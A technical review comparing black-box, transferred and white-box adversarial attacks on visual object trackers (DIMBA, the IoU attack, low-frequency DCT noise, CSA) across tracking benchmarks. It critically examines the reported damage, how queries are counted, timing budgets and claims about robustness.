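DIMBA does slightly more damage than the IoU attack to SiamRPN++ and ADNet and slightly less to TrTr, but all three differences are below 0.01. Both attacks search randomly, and Yin and colleagues report no repeated runs, so these results are best read as ties. The IoU attack is clearly stronger against DaSiamRPN and PrDiMP. PrDiMP's updates may help it withstand DIMBA, since it soon begins to learn from clean frames.

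Strangely, DaSiamRPN has a higher EAO under DIMBA than under the IoU attack, even though its accuracy is lower (48.7% against 53.2%) and its robustness score is worse (1.253 against 1.214). The numbers don't necessarily conflict, because EAO also depends on when the tracker loses the target, but Yin and colleagues don't explain them.

VOT2018 also suits DIMBA unusually well, because DIMBA alters each frame on which the benchmark restarts the tracker. In Jia and colleagues' tests, SiamRPN++ lost its target 250 times over the 60 videos, which corresponded to a robustness score of 1.171. At the same ratio, DIMBA's score of 1.278 means about 273 losses, or between four and five restarts per video. The attacker therefore alters five or six frames of an average video, including the first, and runs a separate search for each.

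OTB100 is a stricter test because the tracker starts only once. It also allows a comparison with the white-box attack introduced in *One Shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking With Dual Attention* (Chen, 2020), which has full access to the tracker and slightly alters only the object's pixels in the first frame. The table shows the AUC, out of 100, that Yin and colleagues measured under each attack for SiamRPN++ with two different feature networks.

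| Tracker | Clean | IoU attack | DIMBA | One-Shot (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 69.6 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 25.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 66.1 | 42.7 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
| DaSiamRPN | 65.8 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 37.6 |
| PrDiMP | 69.5 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 28.1 |
| ADNet | 63.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 31.0 |
| TrTr | 71.5 | 56.3 | 54.2 | 41.9 |

DIMBA beats the IoU attack on four of the six trackers by about two points each, which is a good result given that it changes one frame and the IoU attack changes all but one. But Chen's attack, which changes the same frame as DIMBA, lowers the AUC of the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++ by 44.4 points, about twice as much as DIMBA does, and that of DaSiamRPN by 28.2 points, about three times as much. So for these videos there are clearly changes to the first frame that harm tracking much more than the ones DIMBA's search finds.

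DIMBA has a weaker effect on two other benchmarks, LaSOT and UAV123 (videos filmed from drones). It lowers the AUC of SiamRPN++ by 9.0% on LaSOT and 10.8% on UAV123, compared with 31% on OTB100. For PrDiMP, the losses are 6.6% and 4.3%. Yin and colleagues report no results on either benchmark for random noise or the IoU attack. On OTB100, random noise alone lowers SiamRPN++'s score by more than four points, so some of the loss on LaSOT may have little to do with the search.

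### How strong the noise has to be

A change of 64 is a quarter of a pixel's range, and a viewer could easily see it in a smooth area such as sky. Yin and colleagues measured how the damage to PrDiMP on OTB100 depends on the limit on pixel changes. For the last three rows, they fixed the structural similarity to the clean frame instead of limiting each pixel.

| Noise | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
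| None | 0.695 | 0.898 |
| Random | 0.663 | 0.871 |
| Up to 16 | 0.587 | 0.833 |
| Up to 24 | 0.563 | 0.842 |
| Up to 32 | 0.551 | 0.810 |
| Up to 40 | 0.504 | 0.779 |
| Up to 48 | 0.498 | 0.700 |
| Up to 56 | 0.496 | 0.712 |
| Up to 64 | 0.511 | 0.763 |
| SSIM 0.92 | 0.522 | 0.821 |
| SSIM 0.84 | 0.445 | 0.809 |
| SSIM 0.76 | 0.453 | 0.813 |

At a pixel limit of 16, DIMBA already achieves more than half of its largest drop in AUC, so it doesn't depend entirely on very heavy noise. Raising the limit beyond 40 barely lowers AUC further. AUC rises slightly between 56 and 64, which gives a rough idea of how much these results vary by chance.

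In the main comparison on OTB100, Yin and colleagues report that PrDiMP's AUC is 44.5 and its precision 70.0 under DIMBA, against 46.5 and 70.9 under the IoU attack. The DIMBA scores match the lowest AUC and the lowest precision in the table, but the AUC is in the row with an SSIM of 0.84 and the precision is in the row with a limit of 48. No single row beats the IoU attack on both measures, and no row with a pixel limit beats it on AUC.

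It is unclear which limit applied to the main results. The settings above come from a July 2022 preprint. When Yin and colleagues published the attack in the journal *Machine Learning* that October, they gave a limit of 8 and 25 candidates per round, but reported exactly the same percentage gains over the IoU attack on VOT2018. A limit eight times lower should have changed those gains at least a little, so one of the two descriptions probably doesn't match the experiment.

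### What one query costs

Yin and colleagues report the average number of queries each attack needed against the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++.

| Benchmark | IoU attack | DIMBA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 81,460 | 43,295 | −47% |
| LaSOT | 228,570 | 186,285 | −18% |
| UAV123 | 129,802 | 108,901 | −16% |
| VOT2018 | 96,890 | 98,792 | +2% |

On this count, DIMBA saves nearly half the queries on OTB100, less on the other two one-pass benchmarks and none on VOT2018, where it has to search again after each restart. But the two columns count different things. In the IoU attack, one query runs the tracker on one altered frame. In DIMBA, a query has to run the tracker through the video that follows the first frame, because the attacker can score a change to that frame only by its effect on later tracking.

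Neither version of the paper defines a query, and both obvious definitions are hard to reconcile with DIMBA's totals. If a query means one processed frame, 186,285 queries would be about 76 passes through an average LaSOT video of 2,448 frames. That isn't enough for a single update in the final search, which compares 100 directions.

If a query means one pass through the whole video, as the published algorithm implies, the LaSOT total comes to about 456 million processed frames per video. At 100 frames per second, each video would take 53 days on one graphics card, or 13 days on the four cards that Yin and colleagues used. They may have cut the videos short, attacked only a few of them or run many candidates in parallel, but they describe none of these. A query is most plausibly one run over a stretch of video of unknown length.

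The totals for the IoU attack are also hard to explain. Jia and colleagues reported 21.2 queries per frame for SiamRPN++. At that rate, the OTB100 total of 81,460 queries would cover a video of 3,842 frames. But Jia and colleagues describe VOT2018-LT videos, which average 4,200 frames, as "much longer" than those in their other benchmarks, including OTB100. The VOT2018 total would cover a video of 4,570 frames, which is longer than the VOT2018-LT average.

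LaSOT's videos average 2,448 frames, which allows a more direct check. The reported 228,570 queries per video come to 93 per frame, more than four times the original rate of 21.2. Video length alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two papers' figures. Yin and colleagues may have run the IoU attack with more candidates per round or a stricter stopping rule than Jia and colleagues did, so it is unclear how many queries, if any, DIMBA saves compared with the original attack. At the original rate, the IoU attack would need about 52,000 queries for an average LaSOT video, far fewer than DIMBA's 186,285.

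Yin and colleagues also argue that the IoU attack's queries should grow in proportion to video length, because it repeats its search on each frame, while DIMBA's should not depend on length, because it searches only once. The measurements don't match this. From OTB100 to the longer videos of LaSOT, DIMBA's total grows 4.3 times and the IoU attack's only 2.8 times. LaSOT videos may be harder to attack, but then length isn't what determines the number of queries. Even if DIMBA's number of queries stayed constant, each query would take longer on a longer video.

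If a DIMBA query is a full pass over the video, the IoU attack needs less computation than DIMBA when the attacker can save and restore the tracker's state. Each IoU attack query then processes only one frame, for a total of 81,460 frames on OTB100. DIMBA makes 43,295 full passes on the same benchmark, which takes more computation for any video longer than two frames.

An attacker who can't restore the tracker's state has to replay the video up to the frame under attack, which on average means half the video. The IoU attack's 81,460 queries then require as much processing as 40,730 full passes, almost the same as DIMBA's 43,295. On LaSOT, the figures are about 114,000 for the IoU attack and 186,000 for DIMBA. DIMBA doesn't process less video than the IoU attack even in this situation, which suits it best.

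These totals may leave out some of DIMBA's queries. Training the patch network requires more runs of the tracker, because the network's rewards depend on the tracker's boxes. Yin and colleagues report that the network reduces the queries needed to reach a given noise level, but they don't say whether they counted the queries used to train it. They also don't report how much damage the IoU attack did on LaSOT and UAV123, so readers can't tell whether the two attacks' queries achieved the same damage on those datasets.

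### What the attacker has to control

Each DIMBA query starts the tracker afresh, so the attacker doesn't have to save and restore the tracker's memory, which is the main practical difficulty with the IoU attack. The attacker only needs an interface that takes a video and a starting box and returns all later boxes, as long as it accepts the same video tens of thousands of times.

To use DIMBA, an attacker needs the rest of the video before altering its first frame, because they fit the noise to one particular sequence of frames by watching the tracker fail on it. This is possible with recorded footage that someone will process later, but not with a live camera, where the later frames don't exist yet when the tracker starts. The IoU attack, by contrast, needs no later frames. Yin and colleagues didn't test whether noise found on one recording works on another recording of the same scene.

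The score also requires a correct box for every frame, because Yin and colleagues define overlap against the human annotation. An attacker without those annotations would have to label the video or use the tracker's own boxes from a clean run, as the IoU attack does. The tracker's boxes should work about as well when it follows the object correctly without the attack.

The attacker has to change the first frame before the tracker reads it. Yin and colleagues argue that a viewer of the whole video is less likely to notice noise in one frame than in all of them. At 30 frames per second, the altered frame appears for a thirtieth of a second. But if a person starts the tracker by drawing a box around the object, the first frame is the one they look at closely.

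## Universal low-frequency noise and the time limit of live video

A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. An attacker who wants to alter every frame before the tracker reads it has to find the noise within that time. The IoU attack averages between 21 and 54 queries per frame, and DIMBA needs the whole video before it can start. *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* (Hou, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents a query attack designed to be faster. It searches only among smooth noise patterns and doesn't need later frames.

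### Searching among smooth patterns

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad low-frequency waves to fine high-frequency ripples, each with a weight called a coefficient. In a row of four pixels, the slowest wave is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), which falls gradually from left to right. The fastest is (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), which changes sign at every pixel. Multiplying these two patterns pixel by pixel and adding the results gives zero, so the patterns are orthogonal. Adding one to an image leaves the amount of the other unchanged, so an attacker can try them one at a time without repeating or cancelling earlier changes.

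*GSBA^K* (2025) presents an attack on image classifiers that shrinks the search by using only low-frequency noise. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The attacker keeps only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 coefficients, or 6.25% of the total. To sample a noise pattern, the attacker draws these coefficients from a normal distribution, sets all the others to zero and applies the inverse transform to produce a full-size image.

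A smaller space helps because a random direction in a space of d dimensions typically has only 1/√d of its length along any fixed direction. If the most harmful change to the picture is smooth, a random smooth pattern points toward it about four times as strongly as random pixel noise of the same size, since √(150,528/9,408) = 4. *GSBA^K* justifies this assumption by arguing that the low frequencies hold the essential information in an image, including information about the gradient. If the most harmful change lay in fine detail, restricting the search to low frequencies would exclude it.

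*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) applies the same restriction when the attacker sees only the classifier's final label. The attacker draws random noise in the DCT domain, removes the high frequencies and keeps the best of several starting patterns. The attacker then refines that pattern with Sign-OPT, which DIMBA also uses for its last step.

Hou and colleagues apply this idea to trackers. Their attacker prepares a set of orthogonal vectors, samples noise from the low-frequency DCT space and improves it through repeated queries. They say a "sampling–reconstruction strategy" saves queries, which presumably means drawing a few coefficients and rebuilding the full noise pattern from them. An attacker who sees only boxes can score each pattern by how much it reduces the overlap with the clean box, as in the IoU attack. Smooth noise should also survive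 crop resizing and video compression better, because both weaken fine detail more than broad patterns.

The attack has two versions. In the run-time version, the attacker generates the noise patterns while the video plays. In the pre-generated version, the attacker generates them beforehand but still spends time on every frame. "Universal" usually describes one fixed pattern that works unchanged on any image, so the attack is not universal in that sense.

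### Damage on four benchmarks

Hou and colleagues attacked SiamRPN++, DiMP, TrTr and the 2023 transformer tracker GRM. The table combines their one-pass results. The first benchmark is OTB100, since the clean scores for SiamRPN++ and DiMP match those that Jia and colleagues reported on it. The second appears to be NFS30, the only one-pass benchmark that Hou and colleagues cite other than OTB100, UAV123 and LaSOT.

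| Benchmark | Tracker | Clean AUC | AUC under attack | Loss | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | SiamRPN++ | 0.695 | 0.163 | 77% | 0.862 |
| | DiMP | 0.671 | 0.257 | 62% | 0.877 |
| | TrTr | 0.683 | 0.160 | 77% | 0.867 |
| | GRM | 0.701 | 0.165 | 76% | 0.853 |
| NFS30 (probably) | SiamRPN++ | 0.509 | 0.134 | 74% | 0.871 |
| | DiMP | 0.614 | 0.166 | 73% | 0.864 |
| | TrTr | 0.559 | 0.114 | 80% | 0.863 |
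| | GRM | 0.644 | 0.194 | 70% | 0.869 |
| UAV123 | SiamRPN++ | 0.605 | 0.165 | 73% | 0.864 |
| | GRM | 0.701 | 0.184 | 74% | 0.865 |
| LaSOT | SiamRPN++ | 0.495 | 0.208 | 58% | 0.842 |
| | GRM | 0.699 | 0.194 | 72% | 0.839 |

These losses are much larger than those from the earlier query attacks. DIMBA lowered SiamRPN++'s AUC by only 9% on LaSOT and 11% on UAV123. The transformer trackers are not clearly more robust, since TrTr and GRM lose about as much as SiamRPN++ on OTB100. DiMP loses the least on that benchmark, as it did under the IoU attack, but its advantage almost disappears on the second benchmark.

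On VOT2018, SiamRPN++ loses the object 1,247 times, compared with 250 times under the IoU attack in tests by Jia and colleagues. The benchmark's 60 videos contain about 21,000 frames, so SiamRPN++ fails roughly once every 17 frames. GRM fails 1,607 times, or once every 13 frames. DiMP fails least often in all three VOT editions, with 701 failures in 2016, 941 in 2018 and 827 in 2019.

### Whether the comparison with the IoU attack is fair

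Hou and colleagues compare their attack with four others against SiamRPN++ on OTB100. Their attack leaves the lowest AUC, 0.163. The attack from *Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack for Visual Object Tracking* (2022), or EUSA, leaves 0.236, the cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) 0.324, the IoU attack 0.499 and SPARK 0.629.

At least some of these scores were probably copied from earlier papers. The AUC and precision for the IoU attack match the original results to three decimal places, which is unlikely for a new run of a random search. CSA's precision of 0.471 also doesn't fit the clean precision of 0.905 in the same table, because Jia and colleagues reported a drop of 44.3 points, which implies a clean score of 0.914. The scores therefore seem to come from separate experiments, each with its own amount of noise.

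Hou and colleagues measure their noise by SSIM and Jia and colleagues measure theirs by L2 norm. Converting between the two is hard because smooth noise lowers SSIM less than random noise with the same L2 norm. In an image patch with an average brightness of 128 and a texture that typically varies by 20, adding 20 to every pixel lowers SSIM only to 0.99. Adding independent random noise with a typical size of 20 lowers it to about 0.68, although the L2 norm is about the same. The difference is smaller when the smooth noise has waves short enough to vary within the small neighbourhoods that SSIM compares. With the settings in *GSBA^K*, the shortest waves repeat every eight pixels.

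Smooth noise can therefore have a larger L2 norm than rougher noise at the same SSIM of 0.86. A viewer would probably notice the noise when comparing the clean and altered frames side by side. Some of the gap between 0.499 and 0.163 may come from heavier noise, but we can't tell how much from the published scores. A fair test would run both attacks on the same tracker at several noise levels and report both L2 and SSIM.

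The result tables also have no control with random smooth noise. The share of the damage that random noise caused in the IoU attack's tests can't be applied to the new attack, because some kinds of noise do more harm than others even without a search. *Comparative Analysis of Light Trackers under Correlated and Uncorrelated Noise* found that salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, generally harms trackers more than Gaussian noise. A control for the new attack would need random patterns with the same low frequencies and strength.

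### The 33-millisecond budget

Hou and colleagues timed the IoU attack and both versions of their own attack. The table shows the time per frame in milliseconds and, in brackets, how far it exceeds the 33 ms available at 30 frames per second.

| Tracker | IoU attack | Run-time version | Pre-generated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 150 (+117) | 128 (+95) | 56 (+23) |
| DiMP | 212 (+179) | 143 (+110) | 51 (+18) |
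| TrTr | 611 (+578) | 156 (+123) | 62 (+29) |
| GRM | 649 (+616) | 134 (+101) | 53 (+20) |

None of the attacks is fast enough for live video at 30 frames per second. The pre-generated version would have to run 1.5 to 1.9 times faster, the run-time version about 4 to 5 times faster, and the IoU attack 4.5 to 19.5 times faster. The pre-generated version is close enough that a faster graphics card might make up the difference.

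The IoU attack's times agree well with its original query counts. At 21.2 queries per frame for SiamRPN++ and 31.4 for DiMP, each query takes about 7 ms, so an attacker has time for only four queries in the 33 ms between frames of live video. Attacking LTMU, which needed 54.2 queries per frame, would take about 380 ms per frame, and probably more because LTMU is a slower tracker. Faster trackers allow faster attacks. The lightest version of TaCo needs 5.4 ms per frame on its embedded processor, which would allow six queries in 33 ms.

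DIMBA has no comparable time per frame because the attacker finishes the search before the tracker starts. Yin and colleagues report 43,295 queries for OTB100. Even if each query processed only one frame and took 7 ms, the search would take about five minutes.

Generating the noise in advance cuts the time per frame by 72 to 94 ms, depending on the tracker, so noise generation takes more than half of the run-time version's total. But the pre-generated version is weaker. In the same timing test, it leaves SiamRPN++ with an EAO of 0.077, compared with 0.020 for the run-time version, and GRM with 0.071, compared with 0.009. All four scores are still very low. The IoU attack left SiamRPN++ with an EAO of at least 0.124 in every VOT edition that Jia and colleagues tested.

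An attacker who exceeds the time budget could delay the video, but the delay would keep growing. Against SiamRPN++, the pre-generated version falls another 23 ms behind on each frame, which adds up to 0.7 seconds for each second of footage and about 41 seconds after a minute. The attacker could instead search on every second frame. That allows 67 ms per search, which is enough for the pre-generated version on all four trackers, but the frame would be out of date by the time the search ended, so the noise would have to work on a later one. The tables report the damage only for a search on every frame.

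The measured times also exclude any network delay between the attacker and the tracker. Whether an attacker can insert altered pixels into a live stream at all is a separate question.

### Tests on a Raspberry Pi, a phone and a laptop

Hou and colleagues also ran the attack on a Raspberry Pi 4B (a cheap single-board computer), an iPhone 14 Pro and a laptop. The "Query" column in their results must measure how many queries each device completes in a given time, most plausibly per second, rather than how many the attack needs. The figure rises from 35 on the Pi's main processor to 105 on the laptop's graphics card, and rises again on every device when the patterns are prepared in advance. A faster device has no reason to need more queries for the same result.

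The times per frame fit this reading. At 105 queries per second, the run-time version could make about 13 queries in its 128 ms per frame on SiamRPN++. At 198 queries per second, the pre-generated version could make about 11 in its 56 ms. The match is only rough, since the timing test may have used different hardware.

| Device | Processor | Run-time: queries | Run-time: success | Pre-generated: queries | Pre-generated: success |
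|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4B | CPU | 35.2 | 0.423 | 58.9 | 0.406 |
| | GPU | 22.5 | 0.405 | 31.7 | 0.412 |
| iPhone 14 Pro | CPU | 66.3 | 0.288 | 111.4 | 0.274 |
| | GPU | 61.9 | 0.306 | 95.3 | 0.325 |
| Laptop | Intel i7 CPU | 89.8 | 0.216 | 166.3 | 0.221 |
| | Nvidia RTX 3060 | 105.2 | 0.212 | 197.5 | 0.211 |

The table reports the tracker's success score, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The score on the laptop is about half that on the Pi. With unlimited time, a slow device should do as much damage as a fast one, so the test must have had some time limit. Devices that complete more queries generally do more damage, which is indirect evidence that the search matters, because random noise of a fixed strength would harm the tracker equally on every device.

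Generating the patterns in advance raises the number of queries by 41% to 88% but hardly changes the damage on any device. Each query seems to do less damage in the pre-generated version. For example, the run-time version on the laptop's CPU reaches 0.216 with about 90 queries per second, while the pre-generated version on the phone's GPU reaches only 0.325 with 95. The two versions therefore appear about equally strong for an attacker with a fixed time per frame.

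On the Pi, 35 queries per second would be remarkably fast for SiamRPN++, which has a deep feature network. Naumenko and colleagues chose much lighter trackers because these can run at or near real time on a Raspberry Pi 4 or 5. Hou and colleagues may have used a small tracker for this test, or generated the noise on the Pi and run the tracker on another machine. If the tracker ran elsewhere, the result shows that generating the noise takes little computation, but not that a Pi could carry out the whole attack. At 30 frames per second, the Pi's CPU would manage one query per frame in the run-time version and two in the pre-generated version.

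### Doing the work before the video starts

An attacker can avoid the time limit by doing most of the computation in advance. Hou and colleagues list their own attack and the IoU attack as suitable for "on-site deployment" because, unlike CSA and EUSA, neither needs prior training. For live video, however, prior training is an advantage because the slow part of the attack is finished before the first frame arrives.

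The quickest option is a fixed pattern, which takes almost no time to add to a frame. *TrackFlood* (2026) compares a fixed pattern with a new search on every frame, in an attack that slows down multi-object trackers by overloading their object detectors. The attacker uses the detector's gradients to train one pattern per detector on 17 driving videos, then applies it unchanged to four other videos. The paper calls this setting "more operationally realistic but generally weaker".

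*SPARK* argues that a universal pattern often fails against single-object trackers because their behaviour depends on the object that the user marks in the first frame. However, EUSA's universal perturbation reduces SiamRPN++'s AUC to 0.236, which is evidence that this claim does not hold in general.

A more flexible option is a generator, a neural network that the attacker trains in advance to produce noise for each new frame. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks which search during the video are too slow for high-speed tracking, whereas a generator needs only one pass per frame. Their generator adds noise to the search region, but they train it with gradients from the victim tracker.

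*Context-Guided Black-Box Attack for Visual Tracking* (Huang, Miao and colleagues, 2024) appeared the year before Hou and colleagues' work. Liang and colleagues group its attack with the generators. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack for RGB-Event based Visual Object Tracking*, describe it in a single clause as built "via historical state inference". The two descriptions are compatible if the generator uses information from earlier frames to produce noise for the current one. Neither includes a time per frame. If the attack is a generator, it needs no queries while the video plays, and the 33 ms have to cover only one pass through the network and the tracker's own processing.

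## One query attack and one transferred attack on seven trackers

A generator trained in advance can be fast enough for live video. But an attacker who lacks the victim's weights has to train it on another tracker, and the noise may not work on the victim. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues tested one such transferred attack, the cooling-shrinking attack (CSA), and the IoU attack on seven trackers: SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN (Siamese), DiMP and PrDiMP (discriminative), and TransT, MixFormer and ROMTrack (transformer). CSA uses generators trained on an eighth tracker, SiamRPN++, and never queries the victim.

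The main test uses the 180 test videos of GOT-10k, with one pass per video. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used the published code and weights for every tracker and attack.

### How CSA makes its noise

*Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains one neural network to add noise to the search region and another to add noise to the template. SiamRPN++ gives each candidate position a score for "object" and a score for "background". During training, the program first runs the tracker on a clean crop to find the positions with high-confidence "object" scores. It then runs the tracker on the noisy crop and computes two losses at those positions.

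The cooling loss is the object score minus the background score. If noise changes the scores from 3 and −1 to −2 and 1, the loss falls from 4 to −3, and the tracker now takes that position for background. The shrinking loss covers the factors that set the box's width and height, so lowering it makes the box smaller. This also affects the next frame, because SiamRPN++ sizes each search region in proportion to the previous box. Both losses stop rewarding the generator at −5, which keeps it from adding ever more noise for the same result. The total is

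L = 0.1 · L_cooling + 1 · L_shrinking + 500 · L₂

where L₂ penalises the size of the noise. The tracker's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the generator learns.

Once trained, the generator takes less than 9 ms per search region and less than 3 ms for the template. At 30 frames per second, that leaves about 24 ms per frame for the tracker, so CSA meets the time limit, unlike the IoU attack.

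CSA is a white-box attack on SiamRPN++. When Yan and colleagues attacked only the search region, the tracker's AUC on the long videos of LaSOT fell from 0.496 to 0.180, a loss of 64%. They then applied the same generator to other trackers. DaSiamRPN lost 13% (0.458 to 0.400), a version of DaSiamRPN that updates its template lost 14%, and DiMP lost 12% (0.559 to 0.492). These losses were about a fifth of the loss on SiamRPN++, and DiMP lost nearly as much as the two Siamese trackers.

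That result conflicts with the later study. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues list CSA as not applicable to DiMP and PrDiMP, saying that these trackers have no template or search region. But DiMP crops a search region from every frame, and Yan and colleagues added their noise there, so the search-region half of CSA could have run on both trackers. Only the template generator has nothing to alter, since DiMP doesn't compare each frame with a fixed template picture. Because the study left CSA out of these tests, its GOT-10k results include no transferred attack on a discriminative tracker.

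### Results on GOT-10k

The table gives average overlap (AO), with the loss as a percentage of the clean score.

| Tracker | Clean AO | AO under IoU attack | Loss | AO under CSA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | 0.729 | 0.597 | 18.1% | 0.716 | 1.8% |
| TransT | 0.723 | 0.532 | 26.4% | 0.679 | 6.1% |
| MixFormer | 0.696 | 0.625 | 10.2% | 0.638 | 8.3% |
| PrDiMP | 0.645 | 0.585 | 9.3% | – | – |
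| DiMP | 0.602 | 0.549 | 8.8% | – | – |
| SiamRPN | 0.406 | 0.364 | 10.3% | 0.382 | 5.9% |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.389 | 0.320 | 17.7% | 0.314 | 19.3% |

The IoU attack does more damage than CSA to four of the five trackers tested against both. CSA does slightly more damage to the fifth, DaSiamRPN.

The results are mixed on whether noise made on SiamRPN++ works best on other Siamese trackers. SiamRPN loses about as much as TransT, while DaSiamRPN loses three times as much. SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN have very similar designs, so architecture is unlikely to explain this gap. It may come from the weights, since this test used the DaSiamRPN weights released for OTB100.

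For comparison, the study includes the white-box attacks RTAA and SPARK. RTAA removes 93.4% of TransT's AO, 92.1% of SiamRPN's and 90.5% of DaSiamRPN's. SPARK removes 81.1% of TransT's AO but only 31.3% of SiamRPN's and 34.4% of DaSiamRPN's. Access to gradients therefore makes a large difference, but its size depends on both the attack and the tracker.

The attacks also differed in how much noise they added. In a later test on a variant of TransT, the same researchers measured a structural similarity of only 0.60 between the clean search regions and those altered by RTAA, so the noise was easy to see. They give no average similarity for the IoU attack or CSA on GOT-10k, so some of RTAA's advantage may come from stronger noise.

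### Remaining score, absolute loss and relative loss

MixFormer and SiamRPN both lose about 10% of their AO under the IoU attack, so they are equally robust in relative terms. In absolute terms SiamRPN is more robust, losing 0.042 against MixFormer's 0.071, because MixFormer's AO was higher before the attack. MixFormer is still far better after the attack, with an AO of 0.625 against SiamRPN's 0.364.

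All seven trackers change rank depending on the measure. DiMP has the smallest relative loss, SiamRPN the smallest absolute loss and MixFormer the highest remaining score. SiamRPN ranks sixth by remaining score, so a reader who sees only one of these rankings could easily misjudge the others.

The score under attack is a better guide than the loss for choosing a tracker that may face this attack. MixFormer loses more than DiMP by either measure of loss, but attacked MixFormer (0.625) still beats DiMP on clean video (0.602). The attack does reverse the order of TransT and DiMP, with TransT ahead by 0.121 on clean video and behind by 0.017 under attack.

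The drop in a tracker's score is more useful than the remaining score for studying why it resists an attack, because the remaining score also depends on how well the tracker performed before the attack. In this test, the clean scores partly reflect training, since ROMTrack and MixFormer used weights prepared specifically for GOT-10k and DaSiamRPN did not.

Relative losses become unreliable when the clean score is close to zero. At a threshold of 0.75, SiamRPN has a success rate of 10.1% without an attack and 10.7% under the IoU attack. That is a relative improvement of 5.9%, but a difference of only about 140 frames out of some 23,000.

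The threshold also changes the order of the better trackers. PrDiMP loses 9.3% of its AO and 7.3% of its success rate at 0.50, slightly less than MixFormer on both measures. At 0.75, PrDiMP loses 22.0% and MixFormer 17.2%. If a box's overlap falls from 0.76 to 0.74, AO hardly changes, but the frame no longer counts as a success at 0.75. PrDiMP probably has more frames just above this threshold, where a small drop in overlap is enough to make them fail.

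### Whether stronger attention makes a tracker more robust

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues conclude that newer transformer trackers with stronger attention between template and search region are more robust on GOT-10k and VOT2022. They describe this attention as lightest in TransT, heavier in MixFormer and heaviest in ROMTrack.

The GOT-10k results don't follow this order. Under the IoU attack, TransT loses 26.4%, MixFormer 10.2% and ROMTrack 18.1%. Under CSA, the losses are 6.1%, 8.3% and 1.8%. ROMTrack loses less than TransT under both attacks, which fits the claim, but MixFormer is the most robust of the three under the IoU attack and the least robust under CSA. The three trackers also differ in training and output layers, so comparing them couldn't establish the effect of attention anyway.

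Two of their rankings also conflict with the table. They place ROMTrack first, TransT second and MixFormer third under both attacks, by AO and by success rate at 0.50. That order matches the remaining scores only under CSA. Under the IoU attack, MixFormer is first and TransT is fifth, behind both discriminative trackers. Their other ranking puts the discriminative trackers directly after the transformers. This holds for the success rate at 0.75, but at 0.50 PrDiMP beats ROMTrack (0.696 against 0.678).

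The study also makes a seemingly opposite claim, that transformer trackers lose more than the others under the IoU attack. This claim is based on relative losses, and TransT and ROMTrack do have the two largest. But MixFormer's loss of 10.2% is slightly below SiamRPN's 10.3% and well below DaSiamRPN's 17.7%. Losses vary so much within the transformer and Siamese families that a tracker's family alone is a poor guide to how much it will lose.

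A second study, *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024), ran the IoU attack, CSA and RTAA on TransT and MixFormer, so part of this can be checked. The table shows the relative losses from both studies, in AO for GOT-10k, AUC for OTB100 and EAO for the VOT editions. A negative number means the score rose. On VOT2022, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used versions of the two trackers that also output a mask of the object, and scored the boxes and masks separately.

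| Benchmark | Study | IoU attack: TransT | IoU attack: MixFormer | CSA: TransT | CSA: MixFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOT-10k | Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues | 26.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| GOT-10k | Ye and colleagues | 26.5% | 22.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| OTB100 | Ye and colleagues | 9.4% | 20.3% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| VOT2018 | Ye and colleagues | 47.0% | 38.9% | −0.7% | 10.0% |
| VOT2022, boxes | Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues | 22.7% | 18.8% | 4.7% | −1.7% |
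| VOT2022, masks | Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues | 33.2% | 39.1% | 8.4% | 4.6% |

On GOT-10k, the two studies report almost identical results for the IoU attack on TransT, but the second reports a loss more than twice as large for MixFormer. MixFormer's clean scores also differ (0.696 against 0.716), so the studies probably used different weights for it. If so, the choice of weights matters about as much as the choice of tracker, and most of MixFormer's advantage over TransT disappears.

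MixFormer loses less than TransT in four of the six rows under the IoU attack and in two of the six under CSA. On OTB100, it loses about twice as much as TransT under both attacks. These results are too inconsistent to show that MixFormer's deeper attention protects it.

The mask results need extra care because the two trackers produce masks differently. TransT's version uses a single network for tracking and segmentation, while MixFormer's version passes its box to a separate network that draws the mask. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues point out that a large loss in MixFormer's mask quality may therefore come from the second network.

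CSA transfers poorly to the two transformer trackers, MixFormer and TransT. It removes about half of SiamRPN++'s AUC on OTB100 and 82% of its EAO on VOT2018, but lowers the transformer trackers' scores on these benchmarks by at most 10%.

### What a white-box attack did to the same trackers

MixFormer and ROMTrack may have lost little because they are hard to fool, or only because the two attacks are weak. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues suspected that the attacks were weak and called for stronger ones, since neither RTAA nor SPARK can run on these two trackers.

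Later the same year, Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024) presented a white-box attack that doesn't need a list of candidate boxes from the tracker, in *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers*. The attack makes its own list by copying the single box that the tracker returns 1,024 times, shifting each copy and shrinking it to between 70% and 90% of the original size. It keeps the copies closest to the original box and computes a loss from their distance to it. It then uses the tracker's gradients to change the search region in a way that misleads the tracker, and repeats this for ten steps.

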